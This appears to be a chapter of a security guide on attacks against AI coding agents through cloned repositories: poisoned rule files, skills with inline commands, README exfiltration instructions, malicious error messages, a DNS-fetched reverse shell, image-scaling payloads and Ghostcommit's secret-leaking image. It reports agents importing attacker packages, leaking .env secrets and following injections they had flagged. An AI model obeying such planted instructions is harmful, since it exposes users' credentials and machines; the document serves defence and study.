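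The 84% figure is for 2025 products under permissive settings, and newer models resist crude injections better. But the instruction-file route was still open in 2026. The review agents that Isbarov and colleagues tested still loaded outsiders' instruction files, and a newer study tested rule files against several current harnesses.

### PackHallu

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tried to make agents import an attacker's package in place of a well-known one by adding a line to the rule file. The attacker's code then runs when the developer runs the program. The attacker has published this package, whereas "package hallucination" usually means that a model invents a package that doesn't exist.

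The researchers' method, PackHallu, automatically searches for effective wording for the added line. One model rewrites the line, a stand-in for the victim's agent tries each version on sample tasks, and the search continues from the versions that work best. The attacker needs no access to the victim's agent. For safety, the researchers hosted their substitute packages on a private registry, and the packages only printed a message.

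They drew victim tasks from three benchmarks. BigCodeBench (981 tasks) and DS-1000 (772) ask for a program from scratch, while RefactorBench (43) asks for changes across the files of an existing project. In the main experiment, on BigCodeBench, the attacker tuned the wording on the same harness and model that the victim used. The agents imported the attacker's package in 79.3% of cases on average, and in 67.7% the resulting program also ran. With a simple handwritten injection, the figures were 15.0% and 11.4%. That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since an older search method called TAP averages about 45% for imports in the same results.

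Tuning on one open-source agent and attacking others is closer to a real attack, because a stranger who publishes a rule file can't know who will use it. Averaged over five packages, the results were:

| Victim's harness and model | Imported the attacker's package | Program also ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 88% | 87% |
| Cursor, Auto | 84% | 83% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 49% |
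| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 43% |

All the harnesses ran without confirmation steps. The success rate fell sharply when agents worked in existing projects, to 18.6% for imports on RefactorBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the surrounding code, which makes the added line a smaller part of the model's input. For someone who opens an unfamiliar repository, 18.6% is probably a better guide than 79%, although it comes from only 43 tasks.

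In 27 of 87 recorded tasks, Claude Code used the attacker's substitute for NumPy, a widely used mathematics package, and in 22 of those it cited the rule as its reason. In another 33 it tried the substitute, found that the import failed, and went back to NumPy without trying to install the missing package. It rejected the rule as suspicious in 16 and ignored it without comment in 11. In three of the successful attacks, the model identified the rule as an injection and followed it anyway.

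More capable models were more vulnerable when the harness was held fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger models follow rule files more faithfully. Most current models ignored the replayed GitHub attacks, but the two tests pose different problems. A request in an issue comment for an access token has nothing to do with the project's work. Choosing a dependency is an ordinary subject for an instruction file, so a model that follows project rules well has less reason to refuse.

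Detectors had trouble for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues collected 100 harmless rule files from public repositories, made a poisoned copy of each, and ran five injection detectors on all 200:

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

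PromptArmor uses a language model to check whether a text contains an injection. It flagged a third of the harmless files because rule files consist of orders to an agent. PIShield did better, but it would still raise about 110 false alarms per 1,000 harmless files. A detector that looks for text addressed to a model will find it in every instruction file, so it also needs some way to judge whether the instructions serve the project.

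A person can often make that judgement, because PackHallu's lines are readable sentences and each has to include the name of the attacker's package. An auditor can list the packages that the instruction files recommend and look up any unfamiliar ones, especially any meant to replace a well-known package. This check works whatever wording the search produced, but it would not catch instructions written for other purposes.

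### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task, such as publishing a release. Anthropic recommends skills for procedures that the agent doesn't need in every session. Skills can be in subfolders as well as at the top of a project, so an auditor should search the whole repository for `.claude/skills`. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 6 November 2026 Claude Code with its command sandbox switched on has loaded skills from a subfolder only if the user starts the program there or moves there.

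A skill's text can include shell commands, marked with an exclamation mark. Claude Code runs each command and replaces it with its output before passing the text to the model. A release skill might use this to insert an up-to-date list of changes. The model receives the list but not the command that produced it, so it cannot refuse to run that command.

Skills can therefore carry both instruction payloads and execution payloads. The prose in a skill, like that in any other instruction file, does harm only if the model follows it. An inline command is an execution payload because it runs without the model's agreement. If the user invokes the skill by name, the model has no part in the decision to run it.

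An auditor should treat a command that runs when a skill loads as an execution payload even if the model itself chooses to load the skill. This case is harder because the model could prevent the harm by not loading the skill. But it makes that choice before seeing the skill's full text, and a harmless description can sit above a harmful command, so being good at refusing malicious instructions doesn't help. The scripts in a skill's folder are more like the malicious test code in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. If the skill's text asks the model to run a script, the model can read it first.

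On 14 September 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's automatic mode so that inline commands in skills follow the user's ordinary permission rules, which can block them. If no rule covers a command, the harness now runs it as a tool call and reviews it like any other. A user who has already approved a broad class of commands is still exposed, because a stranger's skill can use that approval too. Before opening the project, an auditor should read each inline command in a skill as if it were a line in a shell script.

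## Malicious instructions in ordinary documentation

A plain-sight instruction is a payload in visible text that makes a harmful request look like a normal step in a project's documentation. A README might list steps to install the dependencies, fill in the sample settings, and upload the finished file to a server for "syncing". If the file contains passwords and a stranger runs the server, the upload gives that stranger the passwords.

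Searches for hidden text don't find malicious instructions written in visible documentation. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the GitHub attacks they replayed, no model followed any of the attacks, but the same filter would leave a visible instruction in place. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) points out that attackers need only neutrally worded text, not malware or code. Projects also need such text, since people write READMEs to tell others which commands to run.

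### ReadSecBench

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often an agent follows instructions of this kind. Its dataset, ReadSecBench, consists of 500 READMEs from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, 100 each for Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers added an instruction to each README's setup or requirements section that would send a private file to someone else, and two other people checked that it looked plausible.

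The main experiments gave Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, access to a terminal, files and the network. An attack counted as successful only if the private file reached an outside server. Kao and colleagues report success rates of up to 85%, which varied little with the programming language or the instruction's position in the README.

Wording mattered more. Direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, but the agent sometimes skipped suggestions as optional. The same article gives a success rate of about 91% for instructions placed two links away from the README. The paper's own maximum is 85%, and neither source explains the difference.

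A smaller experiment, with seven trials per condition, varied how many links separated the instruction from the README. An instruction to upload a file succeeded six times when it was in the README itself, seven times when it was one or two links away, and three times at five links. Instructions to email the file succeeded at most twice at any depth, perhaps because the model treats email as riskier than other ways of moving a file. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow only one level of links. Their results give little support for this, since the upload instruction succeeded in every trial at one link.

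Kao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model in a simulation with 150 READMEs each. In 46% to 79% of cases, the models called a function that would have leaked data, but the simulation did not test whether any data could get out. In a separate test, the open-source agent OpenDevin wrote the correct command to send the file, and the transfer failed only because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The study did not include Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

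### Human reviewers and scanners

Fifteen people at a European university each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified an attack. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews they noticed nothing abnormal, and in 40% they commented only on grammar or odd phrasing. In the remaining 6.6% they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate.

The researchers had asked participants to improve the clarity and completeness of the text and had not mentioned security. The result is good evidence that ordinary proofreading misses these payloads. It provides little evidence about whether an auditor who checks where each command sends data would miss them too, and Kao and colleagues leave testing that to future work.

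They also ran automated detectors on harmless READMEs, on READMEs with an inserted instruction, and on READMEs that linked to one. The first three detectors below are from LLM Guard, a toolkit of scanners, and the others are general language models that the researchers asked whether the file was safe:

| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Instruction in the README flagged | Instruction in a linked file flagged |
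|---|---|---|---|
| BanCode | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

BanCode looks for program code, which most READMEs contain. BanSubstrings looks for words on a list that by default includes "test" and "hello". PromptInjection flagged all three groups equally often, so its alerts did not help tell them apart. Eight other scanners in the toolkit detected none of the attacks.

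GPT-4o and o3 caught nine in ten malicious instructions in the README itself with no false alarms, even with a very simple prompt. Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the language models also missed most attacks is therefore too negative about these two. All the models did badly when the instruction was in a linked file. A detector that receives only the README cannot detect instructions in linked pages, so those pages need to be checked separately.

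### Newer models

Kao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested newer models on a different attack, so their rates are not comparable with ReadSecBench's. They altered ordinary setup files so that an agent would install a package under the wrong name, in a vulnerable version or from the wrong server. Then, without mentioning security, they asked the agent to set up the cloned project.

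The agents caught nearly all obvious misspellings of package names. They did much worse when the name was right but the server was not. The table shows how many times out of ten each agent avoided or reported an untrusted package server before installing from it:

| Harness and model | Outside server named in the README | Server named only in the list of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 |
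| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, Auto | 0 | 0 |

Bagmar and Saraf think the agents overlook extra servers because naming one is routine. They found the option to do so in more than 5,500 READMEs on GitHub, and companies often use it for private packages.

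A capable model can detect a malicious package if it inspects the code before installing it. In a variant with the untrusted server on the user's own machine, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected passwords and keys, and refused to continue. Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package in all ten runs of a follow-up test. When the user then casually asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the problem every time, but the malicious code had already run.

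### Linked pages and code comments

Setup instructions often send the agent to pages outside the repository, where outsiders may be able to post. A developer might ask an agent to read a GitHub issue about an error and apply only the fix that a maintainer recommends, but this doesn't help if the agent can be wrong about who wrote a comment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that made an outsider's comment appear to the model to have come from a maintainer. The attack led the agent to run the outsider's command, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

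Instructions in source code comments can also affect the code that a model writes. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten models on unfinished code with an ordinary comment asking for something insecure. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of the completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% for ordinary coding tasks without such a comment. The best single detector tested still missed about a third of the weak code.

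The models Munir and colleagues tested were small open-weight ones, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, run without a harness. The ordinary tasks also used different code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the comment's effect exactly. In one example, a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request for an insecure feature but wrote it when the request was a to-do comment in the code. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

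### Error messages

A program's error messages can also contain malicious instructions, and an agent can't ignore them because it uses error messages to correct its mistakes. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a study of programs that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, cites evidence that coding agents repair fewer errors when the messages are less detailed.

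Agents do reject some of these messages. Bagmar and Saraf wrote an error message that recommended a package missing from the project's README and list of requirements, and the agents refused to install it in all 90 runs. The transcripts show that the models detected the mismatch.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for error messages from a live service under the attacker's control, such as the server behind an app that a team is developing. Each model received the same malicious instructions either in a debugging file or in the service's reply to a failed request. GPT-5.4-mini carried them out in 8.9% of trials when they were in the file and 93.3% when they were in the reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 97.8%. A wider set of attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code in their default configurations.

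The messages probably worked because they presented the harmful action as the fix for the failure the agent was handling, and nothing in the project contradicted them. The attacker in these tests controlled a service, not the repository, but a cloned project's own code and tests also produce error messages. *VATS* (2026), another study of such attacks, recommends that an agent stop and ask the user whenever an error message contains an instruction.

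### 0DIN's demonstration

When an error message agrees with the README, the agent has no mismatch to notice. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, used this in a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, on 25 June. Their repository looked like an ordinary Python tool, and its setup notes listed one command to install the requirements and another to initialise the tool. Until someone ran the second command, the tool stopped with an error message naming it.

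That command started a setup script. The script looked up a value presented as a configuration setting in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, and ran the value as a command. A domain's owner can store short text in its DNS entry, so the attacker could choose the command. In the demonstration, it opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker type commands with the developer's privileges.

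The user had only asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the requirements, hit the error and ran the suggested command. The terminal then displayed a message that the environment was ready. Hall and Engelbrecht don't give the model version, the number of trials or the approval settings, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Reading every file in the repository could not have revealed the harmful command, because no file contained it. The attacker could also change the DNS entry at any time without touching the repository, so an auditor who looked up the entry and found something harmless might still be attacked later.

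Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats that the payload is invisible to code review. This is true only of the final command. The line that runs whatever the lookup returns is readable in the setup script. A reviewer can see from that line that someone outside the repository will decide what runs on the user's machine, which is reason enough to stop, even without knowing what the attacker will do.

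Hall and Engelbrecht advise developers to treat setup instructions and scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends. They also think agents should show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script downloads. Showing downloads is difficult because a server can send one file for inspection and a different one when the script runs. A harness could avoid this by saving the download, showing it to the user and running only the saved copy.

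### Clean text and dangerous procedures

Following a repository's setup steps can be dangerous even when its files contain nothing malicious. An auditor can read the files without running anything, but the harm also depends on what the scripts download and which private files they can reach on a particular machine. For example, following the same README can do more harm on a machine that stores credentials than on one that doesn't.

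Even when all the harmful code is in the repository, the harm can depend on the agent following the documented procedure. In one test from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the README names a setup script that installs the dependencies as promised but also gives an attacker lasting access. An agent that reads the README closely but runs the script without reading it will miss the harmful code.

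Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, built a system that finds code an agent will probably run during a given task, hides malicious code there, and revises the disguise if the agent notices it. On an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, code that sent data out succeeded in 76.5% of repositories, compared with 2.9% for a single attempt at a random location. Claude Code resisted somewhat better than the other harnesses, but the attacks still succeeded in 65% of cases across four kinds of payload. The attacker in these experiments knew the task and could practise on the same agent, which a stranger publishing a repository usually can't count on.

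"Hidden payload" describes these attacks loosely. Anyone can read the ReadSecBench instructions, which Help Net Security's headline calls hidden. Only their purpose is concealed, so "disguised" is more accurate. In 0DIN's case, an auditor can't see the final command because the repository doesn't contain it, but can find the step that fetches and runs it.

### Legitimate installers that run downloaded scripts

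Much ordinary software fetches code and runs it, so this behavior alone doesn't prove an attack. For example, the usual installation command for the Rust programming language downloads a script from the project's server and runs it immediately. A user who reads only the command can't know what the script will do. Three differences help separate such an installer from an attack.

Origin means who controls the downloaded code. The Rust command uses the Rust project's own address, which a user can confirm on the language's official website. Pinning means fixing in advance what the download must be, usually with an exact version and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. If the file on the server changes, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. Purpose means whether the task explains the step:

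| | Rust's installer | 0DIN's setup script |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Rust project's own server | A DNS entry that anyone could own |
| Pinning | None in the usual command | None |
| Purpose | Installing a language requires running an installer | A configuration value is data, and a program has no need to run it as a command |

The Rust installer is not pinned, so its users rely on the project being honest and secure when they download it. A cautious user can save the script, read it and run that copy.

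Code from a trusted source can also be malicious. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a genuine Python package, in which users downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours. Pinning an earlier version would have protected them. But pinning only ensures that the code that runs is the code someone chose, and an attacker can pin a malicious file too. For packages, Bagmar and Saraf ask whether the source is trusted, whether the name is the one the developer intended, and whether the version has known vulnerabilities.

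The form of a command does not show whether it is a legitimate installer or an attack. *LivePI* includes a tutorial page that gives the genuine Rust install command and then a malicious instruction. A rule against downloading and running scripts would flag the harmless install command and could miss the malicious instruction.

An encrypted connection shows that the reply came unchanged from the named server, but the server's owner may still be malicious. Six of the nine agents in Bagmar and Saraf's table installed packages from an untrusted server over an encrypted connection. Clear writing, a matching error message and a report of success don't show that the instructions are safe either, because whoever controls the repository can write all of them.

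A small, new project may be honest and still look suspicious because its installer is at an unfamiliar address and has no published checksum. An auditor can't show that such an installer is malicious, but has no good reason to let an agent run it on a machine that holds credentials.

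## Payloads in images and other non-text files

An auditor can read every text file in a repository and still miss an instruction payload, because the words may be in a picture. A PNG file, a common format for screenshots and diagrams, stores the colours of its pixels in compressed form, so an ordinary text search for "upload" won't find a picture of the word.

### How an image becomes an instruction

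Many coding agents run on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. When an agent opens an image, the harness or the model provider's server decodes the file, shrinks it if it is too large, and adds it to the context. The model processes the pixels together with the text and can read any words in the image without a separate program. Developers rely on this when they paste a screenshot of an error and ask for a fix. A sentence in an image can therefore influence the model much as a sentence in a README can.

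Images in a cloned repository enter the context only when the agent opens them, perhaps because the user attached one, the task is to match a design, or a text file in the project refers to one. An instruction to open an image is a visible clue for the auditor, even if the file it appears in contains nothing else suspicious.

An image can also bring in text that isn't in its pixels. Trail of Bits targeted GitHub's Copilot agent with text hidden in the HTML that places an image on a page. The page doesn't display such text, but an auditor can find it by reading the raw file.

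### Legible, faint, resized and wordless payloads

The simplest image payload is legible text, which can go unnoticed because reviewers tend to read the code and skip the images.

A person can miss faint text even with the image open. A computer usually stores a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and people can't make out letters that differ from their background by only a few levels. The file records the difference exactly, and a model may be able to use it. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a report by the security team at Brave, a browser company, on such attacks against AI-powered browsers. Those agents take screenshots of web pages, whereas a coding agent would encounter faint text in a project's image files.

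An image can also contain text that becomes visible only when software shrinks the image for the model. Opening the file won't reveal the text, because the person sees the full-size image and the model receives the smaller one.

Finally, an attacker can change pixels in a way that steers the model without forming any words. Computer-vision researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Let *x* be the original image, *δ* the change, and *y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a *δ* that makes

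*P*(*y* | *x* + *δ*)

as large as possible while keeping the change to each pixel below a small limit *ε*, so that the picture still looks normal. The usual search needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how each pixel affects the output. Researchers have made such images work against open-weight multimodal models. The makers of Claude Code and Codex don't publish the weights of their leading models, so an attacker would have to tune the image on another model and hope that the effect carries over. Resizing can also disturb the carefully chosen values. For a stranger's repository, this is a possible attack but a much less likely one than a picture of a sentence.

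Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictured words into ordinary text, helps with some of these payloads:

| Payload | What a person sees in the full-size image | Whether OCR can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Legible text | The words | Usually |
| Faint text | An area that looks blank | Sometimes, if the program raises the contrast |
| Text that appears after resizing | A harmless picture | Only in the resized copy |
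| Pixel changes without words | A normal or slightly grainy picture | No |

### The arithmetic of resizing

If a harness shrinks an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, each pixel in the copy stands for a 4 × 4 block of pixels in the original.

The simplest downscaling method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each 16-pixel block and ignores the rest, so the model receives only about 6% of the pixels that a person sees. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels can make the small image completely different while leaving most of the large one unchanged.

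Averaging adds up all 16 brightness values in a block and divides by 16. If one pixel in a black block is white, the average is 255 / 16, or about 16, which still looks almost black. To make the pixel in the copy white, the attacker would have to turn the whole block white, and a person looking at the original would see that.

Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, blend several pixels near the sampled point. In their basic forms, they fall between these extremes:

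| Method | Pixels used from each block of 16 | Brightness in the copy if one pixel in a black block is white |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 255 if the method copies that pixel, otherwise 0 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 64 if the pixel is one of the four, otherwise 0 |
| Bicubic | 16, with unequal weights | From 0 to about 80, depending on the pixel's position |
| Averaging | 16, with equal weights | 16 |

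The bicubic figure is for a common version of the method, but programs differ. Many also apply anti-aliasing, which blends in more of the surrounding pixels, bringing the result closer to an average.

A program that samples an image every four pixels can't correctly record a pattern that repeats more often than every eight. The finer pattern can appear in the copy as a different, coarser one, an effect known as aliasing. The same effect makes car wheels seem to turn backwards on television. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker chooses the fine pattern so that the coarse one is a picture of their choice.

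### Image scaling against Gemini and other products

Image-scaling attacks are older than multimodal chatbots. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher* traces the recent work to a 2020 paper from Germany's TU Braunschweig. Earlier research mainly targeted computer-vision systems that shrank every picture to one fixed size. An attacker could use the mismatch between the original and shrunken versions to make a classifier misjudge an image, or to slip a misleading picture past human reviewers into a training set.

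*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 21 August 2025, describes an attack through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The user gave the agent an image that looked harmless, but the shrunken version that the model received contained written instructions. Gemini CLI did not show the user this version. The model followed the instructions and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

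The model sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects online accounts. Gemini CLI reached Zapier through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent. The researchers had used the default configuration for that server, which approved all its tool calls automatically. The theft depended on this setting as well as the instruction in the image. With confirmation switched on, the user would have seen a request to send calendar data, but not the words that prompted it.

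The researchers also made image-scaling attacks work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's developer workbench. Vertex AI Studio did display the image, but at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the scaled-down version that the model received.

An attacker has to match the image to the way the victim's software resizes it. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing each require a different image, and software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits first had to identify the method and implementation each product used. Someone who publishes a repository for unknown visitors can't do this for every harness, but they could prepare an image for one popular product. An update to that product's resizing code could then break the attack. Trail of Bits demonstrated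 the attack on products as they were in August 2025 and didn't report success rates.

*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, extended these attacks to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Whenever software transforms a file before the model receives it, the user may be checking different content from what the model gets.

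Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform an image, the company says it should always show the user the version that the model will receive, even in a command-line tool. The company advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems hardest to attack, because the problem isn't confined to the three methods it studied. It thinks the strongest defence is to design systems so that text in an image can't start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

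A size limit blocks text that appears only after resizing, but not legible or faint text. A preview helps when a user attaches one picture, but less when an agent opens a dozen images on its own mid-task, since nobody may be watching. Requiring confirmation before sensitive actions covers every kind of image payload, including wordless ones, because it doesn't depend on finding the payload. But people often approve dangerous commands, as they did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts.

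### Ghostcommit

Ghostcommit is an attack in which the picture needs no visual trick. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Their disclosure has the title *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.*

The attacker sends a project a pull request that adds an `AGENTS.md` file and a PNG image. The instruction file looks like an ordinary coding convention and refers to the image for details. The image contains legible text explaining how to copy the project's secrets into its source code from `.env`, a local file where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

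The attack begins some time after a maintainer merges the pull request, when a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads the instruction file, opens the image, reads `.env`, and writes its contents into the new code in a disguised form. Scanners for leaked passwords miss the disguised text because they look for the usual format of a credential. If the developer then publishes the code, the attacker can recover the secrets from the public repository. In one run, Cursor with Claude Sonnet copied the whole `.env` file correctly on the first attempt.

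The attack works only if a maintainer merges the pull request, the agent follows the reference and then the instructions in the picture, the developer's folder contains real secrets, and the developer publishes code with an odd block of data in it. Someone who only clones an unfamiliar project is less exposed to this version, because a fresh copy seldom contains their own `.env` file and they may never publish any changes. The owner of a malicious repository could still use a picture to give the agent other instructions, and wouldn't need anyone to merge it.

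#### Reviewers that skip images

The researchers tested two AI code reviewers, CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that both flagged a version with the malicious procedure in plain text as high severity. Neither flagged the procedure when it was in the image. CodeRabbit's default settings exclude PNG files from review, and Bugbot returned no findings.

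Antipov (2026) writes in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, a Russian news report, that the reviewers gave no warning even when the image carried a label identifying it as a malicious prompt injection. NSFOCUS attributes this gap to the designers of review tools, who excluded images from review although models could have read them. The coding agent did not exclude images, so it acted on a file that the reviewer had never examined.

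Human reviewers might have caught the image by opening it. However, the ASSET group examined 6,480 pull requests from 90 days of activity in 300 of the most active public repositories and found that 73% of merged pull requests had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

The 73% is a share of merged pull requests, not of all 6,480. It also doesn't measure how likely a project is to accept a stranger's change unread, since regular contributors write many pull requests and their colleagues may merge those on trust. A new `AGENTS.md` from an unknown account would probably get more attention than a regular contributor's bug fix. Still, an attacker who has gained a contributor's account has an easy route into a project that merges most changes without a real review.

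#### The same model in different harnesses

The group tried eleven combinations of harness and model, including Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Cyber Security News identifies ten of them:

| Harness | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Leaked the whole file |
| Cursor | Composer-2 | Leaked the whole file |
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | Leaked the whole file |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet | Leaked the whole file |
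| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leaked the whole file |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the whole file |
| Antigravity | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets, then deleted them |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Refused |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | Refused |

Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but not in Claude Code. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the difference to how each harness chooses files, conventions and safeguards. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between Cursor and Copilot.

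The refusals in Claude Code may not all have the same cause. Sonnet read the convention and refused, saying it would be inappropriate to extract secrets. Opus never engaged with the convention. In July, Claude Code didn't yet load `AGENTS.md` automatically, which may be part of the reason. It now loads the file automatically in some projects, so the July results may not hold for the current version.

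The outcome also depends on the model. In Antigravity, Opus removed the secrets after adding them to the code, while Sonnet and both Gemini models left them there. Removing secrets later is less safe than refusing to copy them, because another program could have copied the file in the meantime. Cyber Security News reports one outcome for each combination of harness and model and doesn't give the number of runs, so a harness that refused in the test might leak secrets on another attempt. A harness that refuses to copy passwords may also still follow other poisoned conventions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Code with the same Sonnet model often imported the attacker's package.

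#### The group's detector

The ASSET group also built a prototype that reviews both text and images in GitHub pull requests. It looks for invisible characters and suspicious patterns in code, and uses a small open model, Gemma 4, to read the instruction files and images. The prototype runs on one graphics card with 4 GB of memory, so a project could run such a check without sending its code to an outside service.

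The detector caught every attack in a set covering 15 kinds, with no false alarms. In a further test on 80 previously unseen pull requests, it caught 49 of the 50 attacks, including all that used an image, and flagged none of the 30 harmless requests.

These results are good, but the samples are small. The detector caught 49 of 50 attacks, so its true catch rate for similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. It raised no false alarms on 30 harmless pull requests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. The group that designed Ghostcommit also designed the detector. The detector's code is public, so an attacker could study it before choosing a disguise.

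Resizing is another problem for any tool of this kind. If the reviewing model and the coding agent's model receive an image at different sizes, the reviewer's version may show a harmless picture while the agent's version contains words. A check against image-scaling attacks has to examine the version the agent will receive, and there may be several such versions if a project's contributors use different harnesses.

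Tools that review pull requests help maintainers check changes before they enter a project, but someone who clones a repository needs to check the images already in it.

### SVG files, metadata, PDFs and notebooks

Other formats can also give the agent something different from what the user sees. Neither Ghostcommit nor the Trail of Bits image work tested the formats in this table, so most of the risks follow from how the files work:

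| File | What a person usually sees | What the agent usually receives | Whether an attack has been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG image | The drawing | The file's text, including comments | Possible by the same route as hidden README text |
| Image metadata | Nothing | Nothing, unless it runs a program that prints metadata | Possible |
| PDF | The pages | Extracted text, page images, or both | Shown against other AI tools |
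| Notebook | Formatted text, code and saved results | The raw file or a converted version of it | Possible |

An SVG file describes a drawing in text. A browser renders that text as a picture, but an agent that opens the file with its text-reading tool receives the text. Unlike with a PNG, the agent may never see the picture, but it does receive comments, descriptions for screen readers, and words placed outside the visible area. An ordinary text search covers all of these, provided the auditor doesn't exclude SVG files as images. If a harness converts the drawing to pixels first, the model receives only what is visible in the converted image, and faint or tiny words become the concern.

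SVG files can also contain scripts. A browser may run them if someone opens the file directly, but not if a web page displays the file as an ordinary image. A text-reading tool doesn't run them.

Image metadata is information stored alongside the pixels, such as the camera model, the date, a caption or a copyright notice. A multimodal model normally receives only the decoded picture, so an instruction in the caption has no effect when the agent just looks at the image. But if the agent runs a program that lists the metadata, for example because the user asked when a photograph was taken, the instruction enters the context as text. Removing the metadata prevents this but doesn't remove words in the picture itself.

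A PDF can give a model two versions of the same page: extracted text and a page image. The file specifies each character's position and colour. A text extractor collects the characters but generally ignores their colours, so white words on a white page come out as ordinary text. Those words don't appear in the page image, which contains only what the page displays. Some tools send the model both versions, including the hidden words in the extracted text. A scanned document may contain no characters at all, in which case its words are only in the page image.

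In 2025, readers found that some researchers had hidden text in the PDFs of their preprints to request favourable verdicts from AI reviewers. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a Trend Micro report by Park, examines hidden instructions in images and Microsoft Office documents that could make an AI agent leak data. These cases concern document-reading tools, but a coding agent would receive hidden text in the same way if it extracted the text of a manual in a project's `docs` folder. The agent has to extract the text first because most PDFs compress their contents, which makes the raw file unreadable.

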